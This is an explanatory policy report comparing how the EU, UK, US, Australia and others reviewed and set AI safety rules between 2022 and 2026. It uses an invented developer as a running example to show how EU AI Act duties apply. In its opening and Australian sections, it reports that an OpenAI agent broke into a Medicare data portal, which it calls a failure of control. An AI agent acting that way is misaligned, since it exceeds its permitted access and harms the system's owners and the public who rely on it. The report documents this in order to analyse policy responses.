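# AI safety rules compared: how the UK, the US, the EU and other governments have reviewed and set them since 2022

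## What AI safety rules are, and where governments stood in 2022

AI safety rules are the laws, official guidance and agreements through which governments try to limit the harm that artificial intelligence can do. In 2022 the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada had each published a draft law or a policy paper on AI, but none had passed a general AI law. By 2026 the EU and South Korea had such laws, China and some US states had narrower ones, and the UK and the US federal government still relied mainly on voluntary agreements with companies. Governments reached these positions by reviewing whether their existing rules were adequate. A review can be a white paper, a public consultation, an expert inquiry or an investigation after something has gone wrong.

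### What "safety" covers

Officials use the word "safety" to cover harms that have little in common. Discrimination in hiring is one of the more everyday ones. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, a paper explaining a bill then before parliament, describes a real case in which a large multinational used an AI system to shortlist job candidates and the system discriminated against women. A rejected applicant may never learn that bias in the software made the difference. Even someone who looks into it often cannot find out why the system decided as it did, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as one reason for having a law.

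Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. Governments fear that people will misuse them, for example to launch a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and that the models will act in ways their developers did not intend and cannot control. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". No harm on that scale has happened, but there have been smaller failures of control. In June 2026 an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) belonging to the US company OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects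 minor.

A country can have rules against biased hiring tools but none for frontier models because discrimination in hiring is already illegal in many places, there is solid evidence that it happens, and the employer is within reach of the local courts. Most frontier developers, by contrast, have their headquarters in the United States or China. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes them as outside the UK's jurisdictional reach. This makes regulating them harder but not impossible, since the EU applies its law to anyone who sells in its market.

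Laws that regulate specific uses of AI are also harder to apply to frontier models. A CV sorter has one use, while a frontier model can write code, draft contracts and answer questions about chemistry. None of this shows that the frontier risk is smaller. A government could equally decide that its existing discrimination law is good enough for the hiring tool and write new rules only for frontier developers.

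### What each instrument can make a company do

Take an invented company, Fernhill, which has trained a frontier model and also sells employers a CV-sorting tool built on it.

A *binding rule* is a legal duty with a penalty or other legal consequence for breaking it. In the EU, Fernhill may not sell employers a tool that reads their staff's emotions, because the AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons. It may sell the CV sorter, but the Act imposes duties on that tool as a *high-risk system*, meaning an AI system for a listed sensitive area or a regulated product. A rule can also bind Fernhill without mentioning AI. For example, UK equality law applies wherever the use of AI leads to discrimination, as *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2022) points out.

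A *voluntary framework* is a set of practices that companies agree to, or that a government advises, with no legal penalty for ignoring it. If Fernhill promises to let government researchers test its next model before release and then changes its mind, no court will enforce the promise. The pressure to comply comes from reputation and from the threat of a law, which works only while companies believe it. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an August 2026 interview, covered in IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public.

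A *technical standard* is a detailed specification, usually from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization, of how to do something such as test a CV sorter for bias or keep records. Fernhill can ignore a standard, but a law can give the standard legal weight. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Fernhill may still use another method, but it then has to demonstrate compliance from scratch.

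A *regulator* is a public body with legal power to enforce rules, and the extent of that power depends on the statute behind it. According to a footnote in the British paper of 2022, the UK's data protection regulator could fine companies for breaking data protection law, but its equality regulator had to go through the courts and could not fine companies for breaking equality law. So a regulator could fine Fernhill if its tool mishandled applicants' personal data, but not if the tool discriminated against women.

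An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without any power to regulate. The UK set up the first in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Fernhill could let such an institute test its model, learn that the model helps attackers break into networks, and still release it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee criticised this weakness in the UK institute, which "is not a regulator". The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about a risk. They asked for a separate regulator that could pause risky training and prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. They also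 wanted to keep the institute to supply technical evidence. A government without its own testers has to trust much of what Fernhill tells it.

### Four starting positions in 2022

The EU was furthest along. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and modelled it on product safety law. Under that law, a manufacturer declares what a product is for, shows that it meets the requirements for that purpose, and may then sell it across the single market. The Commission's draft banned a few uses of AI and set the strictest requirements for those classified as high-risk.

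The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) summarises the common position on the Act that member states' governments agreed on 6 December 2022. They narrowed the definition of AI to leave out simpler software, extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, and excluded military and national security uses. They also changed the high-risk category so that it would not include systems unlikely to cause serious harm. The European Parliament still had to settle its own position before it could negotiate a final text with the Council.

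After leaving the EU, the UK intended to regulate AI differently. In a paper published on 18 July 2022, the government conceded that no British law was written explicitly to regulate AI, and that the existing rules were unclear, overlapped in places and might have many gaps. Ministers nonetheless proposed general, non-statutory principles instead of a new law. Existing regulators would interpret these for their own sectors, trying guidance and voluntary measures first. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport wanted regulators to act on "clear evidence of real risk" and leave hypothetical risks alone. It also rejected the EU's fixed definition of AI, arguing that a government can regulate uses of a technology without defining the technology precisely. This flexible approach would leave the problems the department had identified, unclear law and regulators with unequal powers,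 mostly unresolved.

In the United States, the main document was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 4 October 2022. Biden administration officials framed AI as a civil rights matter and gave algorithms in hiring, credit and patient care as the leading examples. The Blueprint set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection against discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to fall back on. Despite its name, it gave nobody any rights, and its legal disclaimer says that it is non-binding and does not state US government policy.

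Canada chose to legislate, and in June 2022 its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill. The act included duties for "high-impact" systems, new criminal offences for reckless or malicious uses, and a commissioner to help administer it. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. The government planned six months of consultation on those regulations, twelve months of drafting, three months of further consultation and another three before they took effect. With two years needed after the bill passed, the law could not have applied before 2025, and Parliament never passed the bill.

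The four governments disagreed about what legal form the rules should take, but they had much the same systems in mind, mainly software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public service. They said little about frontier models. The British paper mentioned large language models once, in a question about the web content that developers train them on.

### ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit

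OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, on 30 November 2022. *A law for foundation models*, a 2023 essay on the OECD's AI policy website, explains the flaw this exposed in the EU's draft law. Product safety law starts from a product's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no particular one. If a small Belgian firm adapted Fernhill's model to sort CVs, the 2021 draft would place all the legal duties on that firm, and none on Fernhill, because the firm had given the model its purpose. The firm would be responsible even for training data it had never seen, and would risk a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

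The member states' text of 6 December already provided for extending some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but only through a further act that would follow a consultation and an impact assessment. ChatGPT had appeared only six days earlier, so ministers must have been discussing the subject before then. ChatGPT made it more urgent. Lawyers at Linklaters wrote in *European Parliament reaches deal on AI Act* that the chatbot's rise had "significantly disrupted the debate" in the Parliament. In 2023 the Parliament voted to put duties directly on the developers of such models, including duties to identify foreseeable risks, test the model and document how it works. The essay on the OECD's site welcomed this but objected that the wording covered every developer, large or small, and proposed limiting the duties to a handful of the most capable models. The EU's final law reserves its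 heaviest duties for the most capable models.

By then prominent researchers and some company heads were warning in public that advanced AI might threaten human survival. The British government had been wary of hypothetical risks a year earlier, but it now called an international summit on them. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, including delegations from the United States, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada. The declaration they agreed defined frontier AI loosely, as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, together with some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. It named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It left the form of any rules to each country, whose policies might differ with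 "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Governments as different as those of the US, China and the EU could sign the declaration because it did not commit them to passing any law.

The second day brought more practical results. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), a number of countries and companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing the next generation of models before release. The UK launched its institute to do such testing, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took charge of an international report on the state of the science. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had published their safety policies just beforehand at the government's urging. The summary is the host's own flattering account, but it openly includes proposals that participants left for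 later summits. Several thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it, or that governments should test models during training.

Some participants thought frontier AI was the wrong priority. They argued that disinformation and inequality were already an urgent threat to democracy and human rights, and many wanted governments to tackle present and future harms together. The declaration's agenda for joint work, however, dealt with frontier AI.

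### The position in December 2026

Several governments were still changing course three years later. The UK had no law on frontier models. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November 2026 that developers should report incidents and let independent experts assess them, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He proposed an international agreement in 2027. Australia dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails in December 2025, as IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported, but took up binding rules again after the Medicare breach. Its bill is due in parliament in 2027, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Canada's November 2026 budget proposed no successor to the failed bill, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's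 *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), though two narrower bills were pending.

In the table, "binding" refers only to rules written for AI. General laws, such as those on data protection, also apply to AI in all of these places.

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Binding? | Lead body | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | Yes | European Commission's AI Office, with national authorities | Applying in stages; first bans since February 2025, a further ban from December 2026 |
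| UK | Voluntary testing agreements; existing regulators | No | AI Security Institute (tests only) | No frontier AI law; MPs have called for one |
| US federal | Voluntary testing agreements | No | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Still mainly voluntary |
| US states | Narrower laws, such as California's on frontier developers | Yes, within the state | Mostly state attorneys general | California's law took effect in January 2026 |
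| China | Rules for particular kinds of AI, such as public generative AI services | Yes | Cyberspace Administration of China | Generative AI rules took effect in August 2023 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Yes | Ministry of Science and ICT | Took effect in January 2026 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | A law, but without penalties | AI Strategy Headquarters, in the Cabinet | Passed in May 2025 |
| Australia | Existing general laws | No | AI Safety Institute (advisory), in the industry department | Regulator and mandatory duties announced; bill due in 2027 |
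| Canada | Existing general laws | No | None yet; the budget funds a digital safety and data protection commission | No general AI bill; bills on online safety and privacy pending |

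## Running a review: who was asked and what governments did with the answers

A government reviewing its AI rules influences the result before anyone gives evidence. It chooses the question, and even the same witnesses will answer "What would stop people being harmed?" differently from "What is holding companies back?" It also chooses who runs the review. Officials know how government works but serve the ministers whose policy they are examining, while members of a parliamentary committee can criticise more freely but cannot carry out their own advice. The government also decides who may take part, how long they have, and how much of the result to publish.

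By convention, the British government responds to a parliamentary committee's report within two months, and the Australian Senate asks the Australian government to respond within three. Neither parliament can do much if the response is late or avoids the point.

| Review | Main question | Run by | Who took part | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU impact assessment, 2021 | Which kind of law would reduce AI's risks at a reasonable cost? | European Commission | Anyone, through an earlier consultation | Yes |
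| UK white paper consultation, 2023 | How should existing regulators apply a set of AI principles? | Government department | Anyone | Yes, as a summary with the government's reply |
| US Senate forums, 2023 | What should Congress do about AI? | Four senators | Invited guests | Written statements and a final roadmap, but not the discussions |
| Australian Senate inquiry, 2024 | What are AI's opportunities and risks for Australia? | Senators | Anyone, with public hearings | Yes |
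| Australian rapid review, 2026 | How well did government arrangements cope with an AI-driven cyber incident? | Prime minister's department and five other public bodies | Government agencies | Recommendations only |

### The UK

In late 2022 the British government asked Patrick Vallance, its chief scientific adviser, how regulation could help new technologies reach the market quickly and safely. His report on digital technologies, the *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, appeared in March 2023. One of its recommendations was a "sandbox" in which companies could try out AI products supervised by several regulators. Ministers accepted the recommendations straight away. Two weeks later they published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which kept the non-statutory plan of 2022 and set out five principles for existing regulators to apply. They also opened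 a 12-week consultation. Respondents could say whether regulators should have a legal duty to consider the principles, but most questions were about how to make the plan work.

The department received more than 400 written responses and took over seven months to answer them. In its reply of February 2024, it kept the plan, decided against the legal duty for the time being, and gave regulators £10 million to build their expertise. It also conceded that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, once people understood the risks better. But it set no date and no test for when that understanding would be good enough, so ministers could put off the law indefinitely.

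Parliamentary committees asked whether the UK needed an AI law, which the white paper had mostly not addressed. In August 2023, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that it did, and wanted a short, focused bill that autumn. The government declined. Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but did not introduce a bill either.

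Two committees pressed the government again in 2026. The business committee wanted a frontier AI regulator, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for an AI bill because of the "scale and seriousness" of the threats to human rights. A legal commentary on Mondaq reported no progress on a bill under Andy Burnham. It added that ministers had rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off a model in an emergency, and that the next King's Speech, where a government announces its bills, was unlikely before late 2027. British committees have agreed with one another fairly consistently, but successive governments have replied without doing the main thing they asked for.

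### The EU

The European Commission also began its review with a rough idea of the outcome. Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in 2019, before taking office as the Commission's president, so the review was mainly about what kind of law to have. A consultation in 2020 drew 1,215 contributions, including 352 from companies and business associations and 160 from civil society. Officials then wrote an impact assessment, the costed comparison of options that normally accompanies a major EU proposal.

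In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission compared five options, ranging from a voluntary label for trustworthy AI to mandatory requirements for every AI system. It preferred binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost a supplier about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. An internal watchdog, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected the first version of the assessment in December 2020 and passed a rewritten one the following March.

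The preferred option became the draft AI Act a month later. Few reviews lead to action so directly, but this one did because the institution that ran it was also responsible for drafting the law. However, its cost estimates were based on systems with an identifiable purpose, so they gave lawmakers little help with general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT.

### The United States

The US held many reviews, and the answers depended heavily on who was asking. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked how outsiders could check whether AI systems are as safe and fair as their makers say. It received more than 1,400 comments. Its March 2024 report recommended, among other things, that the government require independent audits of high-risk systems. The NTIA, which advises the president, could not impose this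 requirement itself, and Congress did not pass a law to do so.

Between September and December 2023, the US Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three other senators held nine closed forums to take advice on AI from more than 150 guests. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attended the first, as did union and civil rights leaders. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that technology billionaires were lobbying the Senate behind closed doors. The public had no way to judge whose arguments had carried weight. The senators' roadmap of May 2024 proposed raising federal spending on non-military AI research and development to $32 billion a year. It was much vaguer about safety rules, which it left to the Senate's ordinary committees.

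A US House of Representatives task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats published a report in December 2024 with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The task force favoured gradual, sector-by-sector rules over one general law. That Congress ended less than three weeks later, so any bill based on the report would have had to be reintroduced in the next one.

The Trump administration then ran its own review. The president had already ordered an AI Action Plan to strengthen American dominance in AI, and in February 2025 officials asked the public which policies it should include, with the aim of avoiding burdensome requirements on companies. They received more than 10,000 comments in about five weeks. The July 2025 plan directed agencies to remove rules that hinder AI, but it also called for government experts to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Less than two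 years earlier, the NTIA had asked how to hold AI developers to account, whereas the Trump administration asked how to help them win. I doubt that any number of comments would have led either review to the other's conclusions.

### Australia, 2023 to 2025

The Australian government ran a public consultation, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, from June to August 2023 and received more than 500 submissions. In its interim response in January 2024, it accepted that existing law probably did not deal adequately with the known risks, and promised to consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk settings. It dropped the idea of mandatory rules in December 2025 and took it up again in 2026.

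In September 2024 Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard and a proposals paper together. The standard set out ten practices, or "guardrails", that businesses could adopt at once, such as testing systems and keeping records. The paper set out ten nearly identical guardrails that would become compulsory for high-risk AI. AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* notes that the paper also offered a definition of high-risk AI and three ways of giving the guardrails legal force. The government could amend existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law that worked through them, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. The consultation was mostly about how to legislate, and the Australian Government (2024) gave people four weeks to comment.

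A Senate committee gave the firmest answer that November, after an eight-month inquiry. ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft* lists its 13 recommendations, the first of which was the third option, a dedicated law for the whole economy. The committee also wanted general-purpose models, including large language models, on the list of high-risk uses. Some of its reasons concerned the companies' conduct more than the technology. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reports that the senators complained of secrecy about the models, market power, and developers' "disappointing avoidance" of the committee's questions. These complaints are a good argument for making developers disclose more, but a weaker one for treating every use of a language model as dangerous.

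A committee of the House of Representatives reached a similar view about AI at work. According to IDM's *AI in the Workplace*, the committee made 21 recommendations in early 2025, including mandatory guardrails for AI used in employment decisions and a ban on software making final decisions without human oversight. Unions welcomed the report. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry said the committee had "completely disregarded the realities faced by business" after months of input.

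The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser, was more sympathetic to business groups. Its job was to find ways to raise growth. In August 2025 it recommended that the government pause work on the mandatory guardrails until it had finished checking existing laws for gaps, and use AI-specific regulation only as a last resort. By then Tim Ayres had replaced Ed Husic as industry minister.

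The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 followed the Productivity Commission's line. The Australian Government's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, keeps established laws as the foundation and leaves existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. Ministers promised to intervene if more regulation proved necessary. The chapter does not mention the ten guardrails, on which people had written submissions in September 2024, or explain why they were dropped. The main new measure was the AI Safety Institute, which the Australian Government (2025) had announced in November to assess the technology and publish research.

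The Australian Government (2026) replied to the Senate committee in March 2026, some sixteen months after the committee's report. It grouped its reply by theme and nominally addressed every recommendation, but did not accept or reject any of them individually, including the proposal to classify large language models as high-risk. Under "AI safety and regulation", it listed the three recommendations for a new law among those it was addressing, then described the laws Australia already had. It also confirmed A$29.8 million over four years for the institute, which "will not be a regulator".

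### Australia's return to legislation in 2026

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed direction on 15 July 2026, two months before the government learned of the OpenAI break-in, so the break-in cannot explain the decision to legislate. *AI in Australia's interests*, a statement by Albanese and ministers Ayres and Charlton, promised a set of Australian Standards for AI, to become law early in 2027, and a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department. Most of the detail concerned electricity, water and the sites of large data centres, along with protection for artists whose work developers use for training. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told Information Age in *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* that the change was no surprise, since voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot".

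Safety came up mainly as a consumer matter. The Australian Government's priorities, set out that month, included privacy reform, safety at work and a "digital duty of care", a legal duty on technology companies to design their services to prevent harm. The bill to create that duty also covers AI chatbots. On 24 November ministers agreed with the Greens to raise the bill's maximum fine to 5% of a company's global revenue, and WFTV's *Australia set to pass a digital duty of care law* reported that parliament was expected to pass it that week. The bill deals with harmful material and conduct online, which is a different problem from an AI agent breaking into a server.

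The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet consulted on the wider standards in September. Its paper, *Getting it right* (2026), presented data centre investment as essential for Australia and asked what conditions to attach to it. The paper treated frontier developers mainly as possible investors. According to Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026), developers authorised to carry out large-scale training in Australia might have to meet minimum safety expectations and disclose incidents. These conditions would not have applied to a company that trained its models elsewhere, even if Australians used its products every day.

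#### The rapid review

After OpenAI told the Australian government in September that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare statistics portal, ministers ordered a rapid review. The prime minister's department led it, and Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, took part. These bodies knew the facts and could work fast, but some were also examining their own actions. Services Australia ran the portal, and documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that word took nine days to get from its public inbox to the coordinator, the institute and the prime minister's office.

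A parliamentary inquiry was under way at the same time. On 12 October the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence sent Albanese early advice in a letter signed by its Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair. According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, the committee wanted independent experts to have access to companies' systems, and firm deadlines for reporting incidents. It also wanted any company training models in Australia to give the Signals Directorate early access to new ones.

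The government answered both reviews on 10 November. It published the rapid review's 18 recommendations, accepted all of them and said that work had begun. It also announced six duties for frontier AI companies:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- let independent evaluators examine the models;
- tell the government about incidents rapidly;
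- publish safety and security frameworks and keep them up to date;
- adapt as standards and rules change.

According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, each duty reflects something in the committee's letter. This committee got most of what it wanted in four weeks, whereas the Senate committee of 2024 waited sixteen months for a reply that settled nothing. The cross-party signatures probably helped, but the larger difference was that a concrete failure had embarrassed both OpenAI and the government.

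The duties would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, wherever it trains its models. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", according to the ministers' statement quoted by iTnews, and the AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. The Home Affairs department has also told government agencies to complete a stocktake of their own systems by March 2027, looking for weaknesses that AI agents could exploit.

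Several of the 18 recommendations the government accepted commit it only to considering something. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the texts. Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Albanese went further than this wording by saying that reporting would be compulsory. Recommendation 4 is to explore ways of encouraging companies to report incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for those that do.

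Recommendation 8 asks departments to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that took no reasonable steps to stop harm done by its model. Ministers have not yet decided whether to create the offence or how to word it, although some coverage, including HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, treated it as settled. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants company leaders to be criminally liable, arguing that the companies are rich enough to absorb almost any fine.

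#### What is still missing

The government did not publish the report or the review's findings. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age. That is plausible for a document about weaknesses in government computers. But Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, told reporters that the report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections". Nobody outside government can check whether that is a fair summary, but they could if the government published a version without the technical details.

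The proposed law also has gaps. Fernhill, the invented developer, could not tell from the announcement whether it counts as a frontier company, because ministers have not said whether the test will be training compute, capability, revenue or something else. It also could not tell what counts as a serious risk or a reportable incident, how many hours "rapidly" allows, how much access evaluators would get, how large the penalties would be, or when the rules would take effect. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June break-in would have breached the new rules.

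OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it will work with the government on drafting the legislation. Drafters need developers' technical knowledge, but they also need someone able to say when a developer's preferred definition is too narrow. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find qualified people to test models and investigate incidents.

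The joint committee's final report, which made 46 recommendations in late November, tried to fill some of the gaps. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a scheme in which evaluators would work inside a developer with "employee-like access" to its systems. Companies that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Regulators could not base a penalty on information that a company had been obliged to report, though they could still investigate independently and punish what they found. This would give companies less reason to hide incidents, but it might also protect a company that behaves recklessly and then reports promptly, if investigators cannot establish the facts in another way.

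Ministers had aimed to introduce the bill by the end of 2026 but now plan to bring it to parliament in 2027, after more consultation.

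## Passing one general AI law: the EU, South Korea and Japan

The EU, South Korea and Japan each passed a single AI law for the whole economy, within about a year of one another. An Australian Senate committee asked for such a law in 2024, but the government did not pass one. A general law covers banks, hospitals, shops and software companies together, whereas a sector-by-sector approach leaves each regulator to write rules for its own field. The three laws differ more than their titles suggest. Japan's has no penalty for developers that ignore it, while a developer that breaks the EU's could lose the right to offer its model there.

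### How the EU's AI Act works

The European Parliament settled its position in June 2023, negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online. Most of its duties fall on *providers*, which develop an AI system or model, or have someone else develop it, and put it on the market under their own name, and on *deployers*, which use a system in their work. Neither has to be European, and the Act covers systems run elsewhere if people in the EU use their output. It does not cover military and national security uses, systems built purely for scientific research, or people using AI in their private lives.

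Article 5 bans practices that lawmakers found unacceptable, nine by the European Commission's count. Companies may not, for example, scrape faces from the internet to build a recognition database, or use AI to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from their face. Some of the bans have exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition in public places to look for abduction victims, prevent a terrorist attack or find people suspected of certain serious crimes. They normally need permission first from a judge or an independent authority, and their member state must have passed a law allowing the practice.

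High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, shows two ways a system can become high-risk. It may be a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do, or it may serve a purpose listed in the Act's third annex, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. A listed system does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider decides whether its system qualifies for this exemption, but must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, so that regulators can find the system and ask to see the reasoning.

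Other duties are meant to let people know when AI is involved. Under Article 50, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must disclose that it is artificial. The Act places almost no duties on the providers or users of most other AI, such as spam filters.

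### A hiring tool under the Act

Suppose a Belgian retailer buys the CV sorter made by Fernhill, the invented developer. Fernhill cannot claim the exemption for narrow tasks, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and ranking applicants by their work history is profiling.

Before selling the tool, Fernhill must identify the risks to applicants, reduce them as far as is technically feasible, and test the tool against measures it has set in advance. The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and Fernhill must check the data for bias. In exceptional cases, it may process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to find that bias, but only if no other data would work and it deletes the sensitive data afterwards. The tool must log its own activity, and a person must be able to overrule or stop it.

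Fernhill then writes all this up in a technical file, signs a declaration that the tool complies, adds the CE mark also found on toys and kettles, registers the tool, and keeps the file for ten years. Fernhill assesses its own work, because no outside body has to check a hiring tool before it goes on sale. Outside scrutiny therefore depends largely on whether a regulator ever reads the file.

The retailer has duties too, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow Fernhill's instructions and assign oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must keep the logs for at least six months and tell job applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. Before also using the tool to choose which existing staff to promote, it would have to inform those staff and their representatives. If the retailer has reason to think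 the tool is putting people's rights at risk, it must stop using it and tell Fernhill and the authorities.

A city council using the same tool, like other public bodies, must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it, including who might be harmed and what the council would do in response, and send the results to the authorities. Most private employers are exempt from this requirement, although a rejected applicant loses just as much whether the employer is public or private.

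If the retailer sets up a general chatbot to rank CVs, it changes the system's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A developer can therefore avoid helping by adding a sentence to its terms of use, and a small firm that overlooks the sentence could take on duties it cannot fulfil.

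Few of these duties on hiring tools apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

### A frontier model under the Act

Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that the Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not mention general-purpose AI. During the negotiations, lawmakers added a separate chapter for it, with duties that attach to the model itself, regardless of how it is later used. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

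The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model:

- write technical documentation, covering how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations, and give this to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
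- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect copyright holders' refusals to let developers mine their work;
- publish a summary of the content used for training, following an official template.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's parameters, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. Only the summary has to be public, so a novelist can learn something about what went into Fernhill's model, but an outside safety researcher has no right to see the test results.

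Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The main test is the amount of computation used in training. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties. Fernhill's frontier model would count, so Fernhill would have to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously. Fernhill would also have to assess and reduce the systemic risks, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack. It would have to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay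 to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Fernhill does not need anyone's permission to release the model. It evaluates the model itself and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, usually with the help of a voluntary code of practice. The AI Office can step in afterwards. According to Mondaq, it can demand documents, test the model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. That month it wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries and had not taken part in its informal talks on compliance. The summary is one of the easier duties to meet, so the duty evidently had little effect on these companies without enforcement.

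The Act as passed partly fixes the flaw in the 2021 draft, which would have left a small Belgian software firm responsible for a model it had not trained. If such a firm builds a CV sorter on Fernhill's model, it is still the provider of a high-risk system and must do everything described above. But Fernhill is now responsible for the model and must tell the firm what it needs to know about it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that adapting a model makes the firm a model provider only in exceptional cases.

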